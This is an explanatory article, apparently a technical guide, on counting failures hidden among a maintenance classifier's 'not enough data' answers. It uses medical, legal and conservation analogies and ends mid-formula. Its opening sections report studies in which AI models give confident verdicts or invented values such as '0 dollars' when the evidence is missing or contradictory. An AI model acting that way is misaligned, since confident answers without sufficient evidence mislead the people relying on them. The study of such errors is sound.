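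*Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) partly explains why five small reasoning models abstained on only 17% to 54% of unanswerable maths problems. When the researchers interrupted the reasoning, the models could often explain what was missing, even on problems where, left uninterrupted, they gave an answer or never reached a conclusion. A method that monitored for this recognition and then prompted the model to abstain raised abstention rates to between 61% and 78%, and lowered accuracy on the answerable problems by at most 2.5 percentage points.

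#### Missing and contradictory facts in 2026

Newer models abstain more, but their rates vary by model and by what is wrong with the evidence. In *Solving Versus Verifying*, Sadowski and Chudziak (2026) gave six models tax cases with either a necessary figure removed or a contradiction added, such as a couple filing both jointly and separately. The models abstained on 27% to 92% of the cases with a missing figure. Alibaba's Qwen3.7-Plus abstained least often and answered "0 dollars" in up to 47% of these cases, as though an unstated amount were zero. The four models that were most accurate on intact cases abstained on at most 15% of the contradictory ones.

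Sadowski and Chudziak then made a separate call that asked the same models only to check the input. The four most accurate models now caught 75% to 83% of the contradictions, and false alarms about contradictions were rare. The check for missing facts was far less useful. It caught at least 95% of the cases with a deleted figure, but it also reported missing facts in 80% of the intact cases. Some of those reports were arguably correct, because the original cases leave out details such as the taxpayer's age. A model asked whether anything is missing can nearly always find something, so the developer still has to write down which facts matter.

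#### Errors in both directions

CliniCARE-Bench, the hospital audit test, measures both errors on real patient records. Chatrath and colleagues found that the 16 systems gave definite verdicts on 21% to 55% of the cases that called for abstention and abstained on 7% to 17% of the decidable ones. Only 46% to 67% of the "lack of data" answers were correct, and when they were wrong, it was often because the record did settle the question.

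The two errors are closer in number than in rate. The published rates imply that about 600 of the 750 cases were decidable. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, the most accurate system, therefore gave about 58 verdicts without sufficient evidence and abstained unnecessarily about 46 times. In a plant where most machines have good records, unnecessary abstentions could easily be the more common error, and they would add to a queue where failing machines already go unnoticed.

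In one case, a patient with liver disease had fluid in the abdomen, but the record contained no test of it. Without one, nobody could confirm or rule out an infection, so the correct answer was "lack of data". Thirteen of the 16 systems gave a definite verdict, with stated confidence between 78% and 100%. Seven of those answered that there was no infection. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol answered "no" even though its response noted that a key possibility had not been investigated.

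A threshold on stated confidence would not have caught most of these errors, and asking again may not help either. Chatrath and colleagues ran five systems three times on each of 148 cases, and each system gave the same wrong verdict all three times in 14% to 21% of them. Giving one model more reasoning effort barely changed its accuracy.

The benchmark also has weaknesses. All the records come from one medical centre, and three AI models set the reference answers, which matched a clinician's in 91% of the sampled cases where a majority of the models agreed. The systems saw the question and a library of clinical guidelines, but not the full evidence rules, so some of their errors may reflect a different standard of sufficiency. A maintenance model has the same problem if its developer tells it to abstain "when data are insufficient" without defining "insufficient".

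### A diagnosis with a warning attached

*Agentic4PDM* (Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that diagnoses bearings and motors and never abstains. It always names a fault class or health state, and marks that diagnosis as "admitted" or "not admitted" depending on whether it passed certain checks.

Language models compare the machine's signal with a labelled example of each class, identify what remains unclear and request measurements. An ordinary program, the host, controls how they use the results. It makes the models commit to a set of measuring tools before they see any results, so they can't keep measuring until something supports their guess. The host also tries each tool on labelled examples. If the tool identifies all of them correctly, its result counts as checked evidence. Otherwise, the result is only advisory.

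These controls appear to help. When Nguyen and colleagues removed the checks on requests and results, accuracy on a difficult three-class bearing test fell from 47% to 36%. Checked results were right more often than advisory ones on two of three data sets (82% against 65% and 56% against 34%), with almost no difference on the third. But checked evidence was often unavailable, and on the motor data only 30% of samples had any.

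The "admitted" mark also doesn't require any checked result to support the diagnosed class. The host admits a diagnosis if the class was a candidate before the measurements began and the model completed at least one round of measurement. Nguyen and colleagues state that the mark is not an estimate of accuracy, so an operator should read it as a sign that the system followed its procedure.

For a technician, a named fault with a warning may well be more useful than "not enough data", because it suggests where to look. The system named the right class for 75% of 330 samples from a customer's production line. That figure covers all answers, admitted or not, and an operator would need the accuracy of each group to know how seriously to take the warning. Other software may also read the class and ignore the warning, so that "healthy, not admitted" appears as "normal" on a dashboard. The system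 does not yet recommend a follow-up measurement or inspection for answers that are not admitted.

### Questions to ask a developer

- Which measurements and records does the system need before it can answer "normal", and does it need the same ones for "needs attention"? The developer should be able to supply a list for each asset type.
- What does the classifier receive when a reading is missing? A zero, a fleet average or the last known value can each make a dead sensor look like a healthy machine.
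- How did the training data label machines with incomplete records? If "no recorded failure" counted as "normal", the classifier may have learned that poor records are a good sign.
- What happens when someone deletes the vibration readings of 100 machines that the system has called normal and runs it again? Any that are still "normal" need an explanation based on other evidence.
- How often does the system abstain on machines whose records are sufficient? Answering this takes a set of cases for which engineers have agreed in advance what the evidence supports.
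- If a language model makes the decision, what written standard of sufficiency does it receive, and does ordinary code check the result?
- Does the output name the missing item and the rule that caused the abstention, and does that information reach the software that creates work orders?

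## Count abstained cases when measuring missed failures

If a "not enough data" answer never reaches the software that creates work orders, a real failure can disappear from the records without anyone making an obvious mistake. Suppose the cooling-water pump has a worn bearing in March and the classifier abstains. The software creates no work order, so nobody opens the pump. In June an analyst compares the classifier's verdicts with the faults technicians have found, and leaves out the pump because it has no verdict. In July a developer assembles a new training set and labels every machine without a confirmed fault "no failure", including the pump, which is still running on its worn bearing. The next classifier may then learn that a noisy pump with a dead sensor is healthy. Moon and colleagues found a similar labelling error in radiotherapy, where a program recorded empty outlines as "no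 error".

The developer can avoid the false label by marking uninspected machines "unknown". The analyst's omission is harder to notice because it makes the accuracy figures look better.

### An invented plant with 1,500 assets

The figures in this example are invented. A plant has 1,500 assets, 90 of them failing. Engineers have inspected all 1,500, so they know which ones are failing. The plant compares its current abstention rule with a stricter one.

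| | Current rule | Stricter rule |
|---|---|---|
| "Needs attention" | 120 assets, 60 failing | 100 assets, 50 failing |
| "Normal" | 780 assets, 6 failing | 500 assets, 2 failing |
| "Not enough data" | 600 assets, 24 failing | 900 assets, 38 failing |
| Coverage | 60% | 40% |
| Sensitivity among classified cases | 60/66 = 91% | 50/52 = 96% |
| Overall sensitivity | 60/90 = 67% | 50/90 = 56% |

The stricter rule looks safer when judged only by its verdicts. It wrongly clears 2 failing machines instead of 6, and its sensitivity among classified cases rises from 91% to 96%. But it also flags 10 fewer failing machines. If nobody follows up the abstentions, 40 failures go unattended instead of 30, and 38 of those 40 are silent false negatives.

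The two sensitivities differ by a single factor:

$$\text{overall sensitivity} = \text{sensitivity among classified cases} \times \frac{\text{failures that receive a verdict}}{\text{all failures}}$$

Under the current rule, 66 of the 90 failing machines (73%) receive a verdict, and the classifier catches 91% of those, or 67% of all failing machines. Under the stricter rule, only 52 (58%) receive a verdict, and the classifier catches 96% of those, or 56% of all failing machines. Coverage, the share of all assets that receive a verdict, is a poor substitute for the share of failing machines that do, because the classifier may abstain more or less often on failing machines than on healthy ones. Under the current rule, 60% of all assets receive a verdict, compared with 73% of the failing ones. In a plant where the failing machines also have the worst records, failing machines could easily be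 less likely than other assets to receive a verdict.

The failure rate among abstained cases can also be falsely reassuring. Under the current rule, these cases include 27% of the plant's failures because there are so many of them, but their failure rate is only 4% (24 of 600), below the plant's base rate of 6%. A manager who looked only at the rate might decide that they need no attention.

Technicians at a real plant mostly open the machines the system has flagged, which distorts even the first sensitivity. Pavlou, Kurtz and Song (2021), in *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology*, explain that when doctors confirm only a test's positive results, its sensitivity comes out too high and its specificity (the share of healthy cases it correctly clears) too low. If the invented plant inspected only its 120 flagged assets, it would find 60 failures and no misses, and could report a sensitivity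 of 100%.

Suppose the plant learns about the 6 failures among its cleared machines but inspects none of the 600 abstained ones. Its overall sensitivity could be anything from 91% (60 of 66), if none of the 600 are failing, to 9% (60 of 666), if all of them are. Neither extreme is likely, but the plant can narrow the range only by inspecting some of the abstained machines, preferably a random sample.

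### The 3×2 table and intention to diagnose

Medical researchers have dealt with this problem for decades, because scans come out blurred and samples get contaminated. To measure a test's accuracy, they compare it with a more reliable one, the reference standard, and usually enter the results in a 2×2 table: positive or negative, diseased or healthy. An unreadable scan has no cell in that table, so researchers have to drop it or assign it to one of the other categories. A 3×2 table gives it a row of its own. For the invented plant under its current rule, the table looks like this:

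| Classifier's answer | Failing | Healthy |
|---|---|---|
| "Needs attention" | 60 | 60 |
| "Not enough data" | 24 | 576 |
| "Normal" | 6 | 774 |
| Total | 90 | 1,410 |

Pavlou and colleagues recommend using this table with a conservative scoring method called *intention to diagnose*, which counts an unreadable result as a miss if the patient has the disease and as a false alarm otherwise. For the plant, this gives a sensitivity of 67% (60 of 90), the same as the overall sensitivity already calculated. Specificity falls much further, from 93% among classified cases (774 of 834) to 55% (774 of 1,410). Under the stricter rule, it falls from 91% to 35%.

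#### What the rule did to heart scans

Coronary CT angiography scans the arteries around the heart for narrowing, but calcium in the vessel walls can make parts of the scan unreadable. Schütz's German doctoral thesis, *Die Sechsfeldertafel in Kombination mit einer Intention-to-Diagnose Herangehensweise* (2013), summarizes a meta-analysis of studies that compared the scan with conventional angiography. The 120 eligible studies differed greatly in how they handled unreadable scans. Only 26 of them, covering 2,298 patients, allowed the researchers to calculate both the usual four-cell table and a six-cell table that includes unreadable scans.

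Pooled sensitivity was 98.2% with the 2×2 table and 92.7% with the 3×2 table and intention to diagnose. Among 1,000 patients with narrowed arteries, the number without a positive result would rise from 18 to 73. The AUC fell from 0.99 to 0.93. These are large changes for a test that doctors value mainly for ruling out disease.

Many evaluations still leave out inconclusive cases. *Missing values and inconclusive results in diagnostic studies* (Stahlmann, Reitsma and Zapf, 2023) cites reviews in which 40% of coronary CT studies excluded inconclusive results, and only about a third of diagnostic studies adequately reported how often such results occurred and how researchers handled them.

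Some evaluations of AI also exclude inconclusive cases. In *Diagnostic test accuracy of artificial intelligence in screening for referable diabetic retinopathy*, Uy, Fielding and colleagues (2023) pooled tests of AI systems that examine photographs of the retina for damage from diabetes. They report a sensitivity of 95.33% across 45,785 patients, after excluding ungradable or inconclusive photographs because, they say, including them might misrepresent the AI's performance. Excluding them is defensible if the question is how well the software reads a good photograph, but a clinic also needs to know how many of its patients with eye damage the software would have identified.

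Uy and colleagues also cite UK guidance that screening programmes should have a sensitivity of at least 80%, a specificity of at least 95% and a technical failure rate of at most 5%. Pairing a sensitivity target with a limit on technical failures is sensible, but the limit can't replace a count of the real failures among the abstained cases. In the invented plant, a 5% limit would allow 75 abstentions, and all 75 could be among the 90 failing machines.

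#### The statistical objection

Ma, Suri and Chu (2014), in *A trivariate meta-analysis of diagnostic studies accounting for prevalence and non-evaluable subjects*, argue that intention to diagnose makes tests look worse than they are. They assume that a patient's disease status may affect whether a scan is unreadable, but that what the scan would otherwise have shown does not. The readable scans of diseased patients are then a fair sample of all diseased patients' scans, so researchers can drop the unreadable ones without distorting sensitivity. Ma and colleagues simulated 5,000 meta-analyses of a test with 70% sensitivity, in which one result in ten was missing at random. Intention to diagnose underestimated sensitivity by about 9 percentage points (12.6% of the true value), while dropping the missing results gave nearly the true value.

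Their argument is sound for estimating how often the test detects disease when it produces a result. The plant's overall sensitivity, however, is the share of all failing machines that the classifier flagged. That share is 60 of 90, regardless of how accurate the classifier's verdicts would have been on the 24 machines where it abstained.

The assumption also fails by design in a classifier that abstains when its confidence is low, because its performance on the cases it classifies overstates how well it would perform on all of them. The assumption is more plausible when records are missing because a forklift knocked off a sensor. Stahlmann and colleagues point out that nobody can fully verify such assumptions from the data, so an operator should find out why the records are missing before relying on an assumption about them.

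Even under their own assumption, Ma and colleagues found that dropping cases can distort the base rate. When 20% of healthy and 10% of diseased patients had missing results, the base rate among the remaining patients was 9.6% higher than the true one. This distorted the estimated chance that a patient with a positive or negative result was diseased. In the invented plant, 7.3% of the classified machines are failing, compared with 6% of all machines.

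Intention to diagnose makes a "normal" label look less reliable than it is, because it counts the 24 failing machines on which the classifier abstained as if the classifier had called them normal. Under that scoring, 30 of 804 "normal" machines (3.7%) would be failing. An engineer deciding whether to trust a "normal" label needs the real figure, which is 6 of 780 (0.8%). The rule is useful for measuring how many failures a system catches, but the engineer should calculate the reliability of each answer directly from the rows of the 3×2 table.

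### When somebody reviews the abstentions

A more practical objection is that intention to diagnose is too harsh if somebody promptly examines the abstained cases. Piyasena, Murthy and colleagues (2018) left ungradable retinal photographs out of their accuracy figures in *Systematic review and meta-analysis of diagnostic accuracy*, but noted that in a working programme all these patients would go to an ophthalmologist. Counting a diseased patient who sees a specialist the following week as a miss would be misleading.

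Ma and colleagues recalculated the coronary results with the unreadable scans counted in four ways, each of which has a rough equivalent in a plant.

| How researchers count unreadable scans | Sensitivity | Specificity | Equivalent in a plant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave them out | 98.0% | 87.4% | The evaluation ignores abstained machines |
| As positive | 98.1% | 75.9% | Engineers inspect every abstained machine |
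| As negative | 91.7% | 89.0% | Nobody acts on any abstained machine |
| Intention to diagnose | 91.7% | 76.2% | Nobody acts on the failing ones, and engineers inspect the healthy ones |

No plant could follow the last policy, intention to diagnose, on purpose, because it would have to know which machines were failing. The policy combines the sensitivity of a plant that ignores its abstentions with roughly the specificity of one that inspects them all. *Diagnosis of obstructive coronary artery disease using computed tomography angiography*, a later meta-analysis that uses the rule, therefore calls it a "worst case scenario". A plant that knows its default action, what happens to an abstained case if nobody intervenes, should use the row that matches it.

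Most plants fall somewhere between inspecting everything and inspecting nothing. Let $r$ be the share of failing abstained machines that somebody finds in time. Then

$$\text{share of failures found} = \frac{\text{failures flagged} + r \times \text{failures among abstained cases}}{\text{all failures}}.$$

For the current rule this is $(60 + 24r)/90$. It equals 67% if nobody follows up and 93% if follow-up finds every failure. It equals 91% if follow-up catches the same share of failures among abstained cases as the classifier catches among the cases it classifies. An operator who doesn't know $r$ can report 67% as the low figure and 91% as the high one, as long as readers understand the assumption behind the 91%.

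The formula also shows when the stricter rule is worth adopting. The stricter rule finds $(50 + 38r)/90$ of the failures, which is more than the current rule finds only if $r$ is above 71%. That level is hard to reach, and the stricter rule makes it harder by adding 300 machines to the queue. Suppose the plant can carry out 300 inspections, chooses the abstained machines at random and detects every failure among those it inspects. It would find 72 failures in all under the current rule, where 300 inspections cover half the queue, but about 63 under the stricter rule, where they cover a third.

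Low overall sensitivity can come from poor input data rather than from the classifier. *The effectiveness of coronary computed tomography angiography and functional testing*, another meta-analysis, reports that most of its unreadable scans came from studies with older scanners, and that counting them conservatively lowered the test's sensitivity and specificity. A plant with many dead sensors may gain more from replacing them than from buying better software.

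### Severe crashes that left the evaluation

The two sensitivities diverge in the same way in real data from a study of road crashes. In *Toward Auditable and Calibrated AI for Dementia-Related Crash Severity Prediction*, Chhetri, Baitullah and Das (2026) used Texas police records of crashes involving people reported to have dementia. Their program sorted each crash into one of three levels of injury. They tested it on 718 records, 73 of which described fatal or severe crashes, and let it abstain on those where it was least confident.

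The numbers of severe crashes flagged in this table follow from the sensitivities and case counts in the study.

| Coverage | Severe crashes deferred | Severe crashes flagged | Sensitivity among classified cases | Overall sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0 | 28 | 38% | 38% |
| 90% | 7 | 25 | 38% | 34% |
| 80% | 16 | 21 | 37% | 29% |
| 70% | 25 | 19 | 40% | 26% |

As coverage fell to 70%, the program's main score, an average across the three levels of injury, improved from 0.522 to 0.573. Its sensitivity to severe crashes among classified cases hardly changed, but the number of severe crashes it flagged fell by about a third, from 28 to 19. Chhetri and colleagues state that they assigned no outcome to the deferred cases and that their figures do not describe performance after human review. A reader who saw only the main score could still conclude that the program had become better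 at finding severe crashes.

The case for deferring is still stronger here than in the invented plant. Without abstention, the program would have flagged only 9 of the 25 severe crashes that it deferred at 70% coverage. Reviewers would need to recognize more than 36% of those crashes to improve on the program alone, compared with 71% in the plant. But they would have to read 215 records, of which 12% were severe crashes, barely more than the 10% in the whole test set, so the program's low confidence was a weak guide to severity. With only 73 severe crashes and a single split of the data, these percentages could easily differ in another sample.

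### Six outcomes for air conditioners

In *Evaluating Fault Detection and Diagnostics Tools with Simulations*, Purdue University researchers Yuill, Cheung and Braun (2014) gave abstention its own category when they evaluated software that diagnoses faults in air conditioners. They fed the software temperatures and other readings from units whose condition they knew, and sorted the results into six categories. "No Response" means the software could not answer under the given conditions. The others are a correct answer, a false alarm, a missed fault, a misdiagnosis (the software detects a fault but names the wrong one) and "No Diagnosis" (it detects a fault but cannot name it).

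A plant could usefully copy the distinction between "No Response" and "No Diagnosis". As Yuill and colleagues point out, a technician who learns that something is wrong can investigate further, even without a named fault. A single "not enough data" category would group machines that show signs of trouble with machines about which the system has no information.

Their false-alarm rate, however, leaves out every "No Response". A program could therefore lower its rate by declining to answer for the healthy units it was most likely to flag. A buyer would also need the "No Response" rate to notice this.

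For example, one widely used program, which the study calls C, gave 8,726 responses. The simulated library held 14,074 cases, so if the researchers ran the program on all of them, it gave no response to about 38%. Yuill and colleagues do not state this rate, but they report that the program answered "no fault" only 108 times and that 99 of those units had a fault. Most of the simulated units were faulty, so the "no fault" answers would be wrong less often in the field.

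Program C also had a very low missed-detection rate, which the researchers attribute to oversensitive detection. A program that reports a fault in nearly every unit it responds to will miss few faults among those units, but it does not help the owner of a faulty unit that gets no response.

Purdue University's *FDD Evaluator*, an online version of the method, likewise classifies "No Response" as one of the six outcomes. Its results page has headings for the rates of false alarms, misdiagnoses, missed detections and "No Diagnosis", but none for "No Response". In their workshop slides, *An Evaluator for FDD Algorithms*, Yuill and Braun (2014) outlined a further measure, the economic value of a diagnostic program, and listed what to do with "No Response" and "No Diagnosis" as a "mystery".

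No fixed penalty for abstaining would suit every case because, as with Chow's rule, the right penalty depends on whether someone then handles the case. These programs were mostly tools for spot checks, so a technician was usually beside the unit and could check it by hand.

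## Estimate how many failures the category contains

The engineers at the invented plant inspected all 600 abstained assets and found that 24 were failing. Few plants can do that, so most have to estimate the number. One way is to assume that abstained assets fail as often as classified ones, but the estimate could be too high or too low. In the invented plant, it would be 44, almost twice the true number. *One-quarter of freshwater fauna threatened with extinction* makes the same assumption about species with too little data in its best estimate of how many species are threatened. It also gives a lower figure, which treats all of those species as safe, and an upper one, which treats them all as threatened.

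### Records can be missing because of the failure

A neglected pump may have both few work orders and a worn bearing because nobody looks after it. A failing pump can also interrupt its own sensor data, when vibration shakes a sensor loose or heat damages a cable. Both effects make failures more common among abstained cases. But a pump that has run for ten years without trouble may also have few work orders, because nobody needed to write one.

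All of this can happen at one site, and the data alone cannot show why records are missing, as Stahlmann and colleagues warn about medical tests. Evidence from hospitals and conservation shows that the failure rate among abstained cases can be well below or well above the rate among other cases.

#### A sepsis model that abstained less often on septic patients

COMPOSER is a program that estimates every hour whether a hospital patient is about to develop sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Shashikumar, Wardi and colleagues trained and tested it on records of 515,720 patients in the emergency departments and intensive care units of two US health systems (*Artificial intelligence sepsis prediction algorithm learns to say "I don't know"*, 2021). Before it gives a risk score, COMPOSER compares the patient's record with two sets of past examples, one septic and one not. If the record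 resembles neither set, COMPOSER returns "indeterminate".

Across more than 6 million hourly time windows, COMPOSER returned this output for about 20% of the non-septic windows and 8% of the septic ones. The rate was higher for non-septic windows both in intensive care (25% to 28%, compared with 12% to 14% for septic windows) and in emergency departments (14% to 16%, compared with 7% to 10%).

About 3% of the windows in the published results were septic. At these abstention rates, only about 1% of the indeterminate windows, or roughly 12,000, would have been septic. COMPOSER scored other windows for most of these patients. It rejected every septic window for a median of 1.1% of septic patients, which would be about 300 of the 27,286 in the test groups. COMPOSER raised no alarm in the septic window for between 4% and 10% of septic patients, so abstention probably accounts for a minority of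 its misses.

This is the best-measured case of a "not enough data" category that contains few failures, but a plant should not expect the same result. The researchers partly designed for it by choosing the two sets of examples with a score that penalizes missed sepsis more than false alarms. They report that this let them control the two abstention rates independently. Hospital staff also tend to take more measurements from sicker patients, while a neglected pump gets fewer. Finally, COMPOSER tries again every hour with new measurements, but retrying does not help with a dead sensor until someone replaces it.

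The study's definition of sepsis may also hide some failures. A patient counted as septic only if clinicians had ordered blood cultures and several days of antibiotics and the record showed organ dysfunction. If nobody suspected the infection, the patient counted as non-septic. The study therefore cannot identify cases that both COMPOSER and the hospital missed.

#### Species without enough data

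The Red List, kept by the International Union for Conservation of Nature (IUCN), grades species by extinction risk. Assessors label a species "Data Deficient" when they have too little information to grade it. Cazalis, Santini and colleagues (2023), in *Prioritizing the reassessment of data-deficient species on the IUCN Red List*, report that 14% of assessed species have this label. The label is a call for more data and not a category of threat, as *The entanglement between the IUCN Red List and international biodiversity law* explains. But conservation laws often protect only species formally listed as threatened, so a Data Deficient species may get no protection, much as a pump gets no work order when the classifier abstains.

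Borgelt, Dorber and colleagues (2022), in *More than half of data deficient species predicted to be threatened*, trained a classifier on 28,363 graded species, using information such as their range and the human pressures within it. They then applied it to 7,699 Data Deficient species and predicted that 56% were threatened, compared with 28% of graded species. The share varied between groups, from 26% of Data Deficient sharks and rays to 85% of amphibians (960 of 1,130). A fleet-wide average could hide similar differences between asset types.

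These figures are predictions, and other models give different ones. For mammals, Borgelt and colleagues predict that 61% of Data Deficient species are threatened, while *Applying habitat and population-density models to land-cover time series* puts the share at 22%, slightly below the 26% for graded mammals. For reptiles, estimates range from 19%, in an earlier study of land species, to 59%. *Ongoing declines for the world's amphibians in the face of emerging threats* assumes only that Data Deficient amphibians are threatened at least as often as other amphibians, 41% of which are threatened.

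*Effectiveness of South Africa's network of protected areas* used a neural network to grade 116 plant species that were Data Deficient or had never been assessed, and placed 60% in the lowest risk category. The study's explanation is that many such species live in remote places, where people rarely collect data but also do little damage. Similarly, a standby pump in a locked building may have few records and be in good condition because people rarely use it.

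A plant could train a model on its well-documented machines and apply it to the others, as Borgelt and colleagues did with species. The disagreement over mammals is a good reason to use such a model only to choose which machines to inspect first. The plant would still have to open some of the machines to learn the failure rate.

### Draw an audit sample

An audit sample is a random sample of abstained cases that engineers inspect to determine their true state. Tang, Blasingame and colleagues (2026), in *Design-Based Validation Method of EHR Algorithms to Address Partial Verification Bias*, describe a similar design for programs that search hospital records for patients with a given condition. Clinicians review every patient the program flags and a random sample of those it doesn't, then scale up the result from the sample. A plant could use the following procedure.

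1. Export a list of every asset that is "not enough data" on a chosen day, with its site, its asset type and the reason for the abstention.
2. Divide the list into groups whose failure rates may differ. Site and asset type are the natural choices, but 14 sites and 16 asset types would make 224 groups, far too many for 150 inspections. It is better to merge similar ones, for example into old and new sites.
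3. Use a random number generator to draw assets from each group. Technicians should not swap a machine that is hard to reach for one nearby, because the machines that are hard to reach may be the neglected ones.
4. Inspect each machine soon, with a method that can detect the fault without the missing records, such as a portable vibration meter. Agree beforehand on what counts as failing.
5. Scale up the result for each group and add the groups together. If group $h$ contains $N_h$ abstained assets, of which engineers inspect $n_h$ and find $f_h$ failing, then

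$$\text{estimated failures} = \sum_h N_h\,\frac{f_h}{n_h}.$$

The last step matters whenever engineers inspect some groups more heavily than others. Suppose 120 of the 600 abstained assets are at an old site and 480 are at a new one. Engineers inspect 75 at each site and find 5 failures at the old site and 1 at the new one. The raw rate is 6 in 150, or 4%, which would put 24 failures in the category. But the old site supplied half the sample and has only a fifth of the assets. The weighted estimate is $120 \times 5/75 + 480 \times 1/75$, or about 14 failures.

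Inspectors also miss some faults. If they detect only 80% of them, 6 detected failures imply about 7 or 8 real ones. A second engineer can re-inspect some of the machines to estimate roughly how many faults the first one missed. Inspectors may look less carefully if they know that the system found nothing wrong with a machine, so it helps to mix some flagged machines into their list without marking which are which.

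#### How precise the estimate is

Suppose the plant draws its 150 assets at random from all 600 and finds 6 failures. The estimated failure rate is 4%, with an exact 95% interval of about 1.5% to 8.5%, or 9 to 51 assets. A sample of 150 would contain 6 or more failures only 2.5% of the time if the true rate were at the lower limit, and 6 or fewer only 2.5% of the time if it were at the upper limit.

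That calculation treats the 600 assets as an unlimited population, but the plant has inspected a quarter of them and already knows their state. Accounting for this narrows the range to between 11 and 47 failures. If the plant has flagged 60 failing machines and wrongly cleared 6, its overall sensitivity is between 53% and 78%, with a best estimate of 67%. This interval is wide, but before the audit it was 9% to 91%.

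Finding no failures also limits how high the failure rate could be, and as with clean records of comparable pumps, the limit depends on how many there are. By the *rule of three*, the 95% upper limit after $n$ clean inspections is about $3/n$. After 150, the plant can rule out a rate above 2%, but the category could still contain 12 failing machines. Small samples are a poor basis for judging single sites, since 10 clean inspections at one site still allow a failure rate of about 26%. This is slightly below the 30% the rule gives, because the rule is only approximate for small samples.

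Before the audit, a plant can work out how many inspections it needs. With $N$ abstained assets, $m$ inspections and an expected failure rate of $p$, the planning formula that Tang and colleagues give leads to a margin of error of approximately

$$1.96\sqrt{\left(1-\frac{m}{N}\right)\frac{p(1-p)}{m}}.$$

For 600 assets and an expected failure rate of 4%, 150 inspections give a margin of error of 2.7 percentage points, and 300 give 1.6. The plant should calculate an exact interval after the inspections, because this approximation is poor when the sample contains very few failures.

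A plant can also start with a small pilot and then send more inspectors to the groups where failures seem concentrated. In simulations by Tang and colleagues, this made estimates more precise when missed cases were clustered in certain risk groups, but it helped little when the risk scores predicted missed cases poorly.

### The elusion test in legal document review

Lawyers have done audits of this kind for years. In a US lawsuit, each side may have to search hundreds of thousands of files and hand over the relevant ones. In an *elusion test*, lawyers read a random sample of the documents that the search set aside, to estimate how many relevant ones it missed. The customary sample is about 2,400 documents. *Heuristic Stopping Rules For Technology-Assisted Review* (2021) traces the number to a calculation for 95% confidence and a margin of error of 2 percentage points, and describes an "odd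 fixation" on 2,399. Among 600,000 set-aside documents, that margin of error is 12,000 documents.

A patent dispute in 2023 shows how hard the results can be to interpret. The company Deal Genius sampled 2,397 documents from its discard pile and found 2 relevant ones, a rate of 0.08%. Philip Favro, whom the court had appointed to settle disputes over the search, estimated from this rate that about 530 of the 662,502 documents then in the pile were relevant. That is nearly ten times the 54 documents the company had just handed over. But with only 2 relevant documents in the sample, the 95% interval runs from about 70 to 2,000.

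Deal Genius then ran one more search and found 28 relevant documents, none of which had been in the sample. In *Order Addressing the Parties' Dispute re Elusion Testing and Additional Search Terms*, Favro writes that this raised questions about the reliability of the test, and he ordered the company to review the results of a further search. The order was sensible, but the 28 documents are weak evidence against the test, because an audit can estimate how many failures there are without finding any particular one. The sample covered only 0.4% of the pile, so it had about a 90% chance of missing all 28 even if the company drew it perfectly.

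A large discard pile can contain many misses even if they make up a small share of it, as with the invented plant's abstained cases. *Artificial Intelligence in Document Review* (2026) gives an example with a million documents, 100,000 of them relevant. If 5% of the 900,000 discarded documents are relevant, the search has missed 45,000 and found only 55% of the relevant documents.

#### Misses outside the sampled pile

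A sample drawn only from the discard pile also misses documents that a person has wrongly rejected. *Gen AI TAR* (Cameron, 2026) describes a comparison of two reviews of 45,004 documents by the law firm Redgrave. In one review, software chose documents for 24 people to read. A sample of the documents that the software had set aside contained nothing relevant, which gave an estimate that the review had found 100% of the relevant documents. A random sample of the whole collection gave an estimate of 64%. The reviewers had read many of the missing documents and marked them "not relevant", which kept them out of the first sample.

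The 64% is uncertain because one expert set the standard, and he marked only 73 documents in his sample of 1,000 as relevant. When the researchers later showed him an AI system's reasons for disagreeing with him, he changed his mind about ten more documents. Nobody checked whether those changes were correct. Even so, the gap between 100% and 64% is too large to be sampling error.

Some courts now require broader samples. ACEDS's *The Elusion Illusion and the AI Revolution* reports that in April 2025 a judge in a case about insulin prices rejected a plan to sample only the discard pile and ordered a sample of the full collection. The article's author has advised the plaintiffs' lawyers in that case, so he is not neutral, but the argument is sound.

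In a plant, the equivalent of a wrongly rejected document is a flagged pump with a worn bearing that a technician visits and records as "no fault found". An audit of only the "not enough data" group will miss that pump, as well as any failing pump that the system has labelled "normal". To estimate overall sensitivity, the plant also needs smaller samples from the "no fault found" and "normal" groups.

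### Verification bias

*Verification bias* occurs when analysts treat the cases with a confirmed diagnosis as though they represented all cases. It inflates sensitivity when technicians open mostly flagged machines. *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* explains that doctors recommend a prostate biopsy only for men whose blood level of a protein called PSA is above a threshold, which makes prostate cancer screening prone to this bias.

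Arifin and Yusof (2025), in *Correcting for partial verification bias in diagnostic accuracy studies*, use data on 2,688 patients who had a heart scan for narrowed arteries. Only 471 of them then had the invasive test that settles the diagnosis, most after a positive scan.

| Scan result | All patients | Patients with the invasive test | Of those, diseased |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 1,423 | 427 | 195 |
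| Negative | 1,265 | 44 | 5 |

The scan detected 195 of the 200 diseased patients who had both tests, a sensitivity of 97.5%. But doctors had checked 30% of the positive scans and only 3% of the negative ones, so most of the scan's misses would have gone unnoticed.

#### The Begg-Greenes correction

A method devised by Begg and Greenes fills in the missing diagnoses. As *Adjusting for verification bias in diagnostic accuracy measures* describes it, researchers take the share of diseased patients among those with a confirmed diagnosis and apply it to the unconfirmed patients with the same test result. For the heart scans, this gives

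$$\text{diseased with a positive scan} = 1{,}423 \times \frac{195}{427} \approx 650, \qquad \text{diseased with a negative scan} = 1{,}265 \times \frac{5}{44} \approx 144.$$

The corrected sensitivity is $650/(650+144)$, or 82%. The scan misses about 18% of diseased patients instead of 2.5%.

Much of this correction depends on just 5 patients. The exact 95% interval for 5 in 44 runs from about 4% to 25%, and that uncertainty alone would put the sensitivity anywhere from 68% to 93%. *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* warns about this situation, in which researchers have observed few false negatives. A plant that has inspected none of the machines on which its classifier abstained cannot use the method, because it has no share to apply.

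The correction also requires that, among patients with the same scan result, those who had the invasive test were no more likely to be diseased than those who did not. The method can allow for recorded differences such as age, or site and asset type in a plant. But *Statistical methods for evaluating the fine needle aspiration cytology procedure* states that disease may affect who gets the confirming test only through the test result and other recorded information. This condition fails if a technician opens a pump because it sounds bad and doesn't record that reason.

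The error can be large. Suppose technicians have opened 60 of the 600 abstained machines for reasons of their own and found 12 failing. Begg-Greenes applies that 20% to the whole category and estimates 120 failures. Now let $k$ be how many times more likely technicians were to open a failing machine than a healthy one. With $f$ failing and $h$ healthy machines among those opened, and $N$ in the category, the estimate becomes

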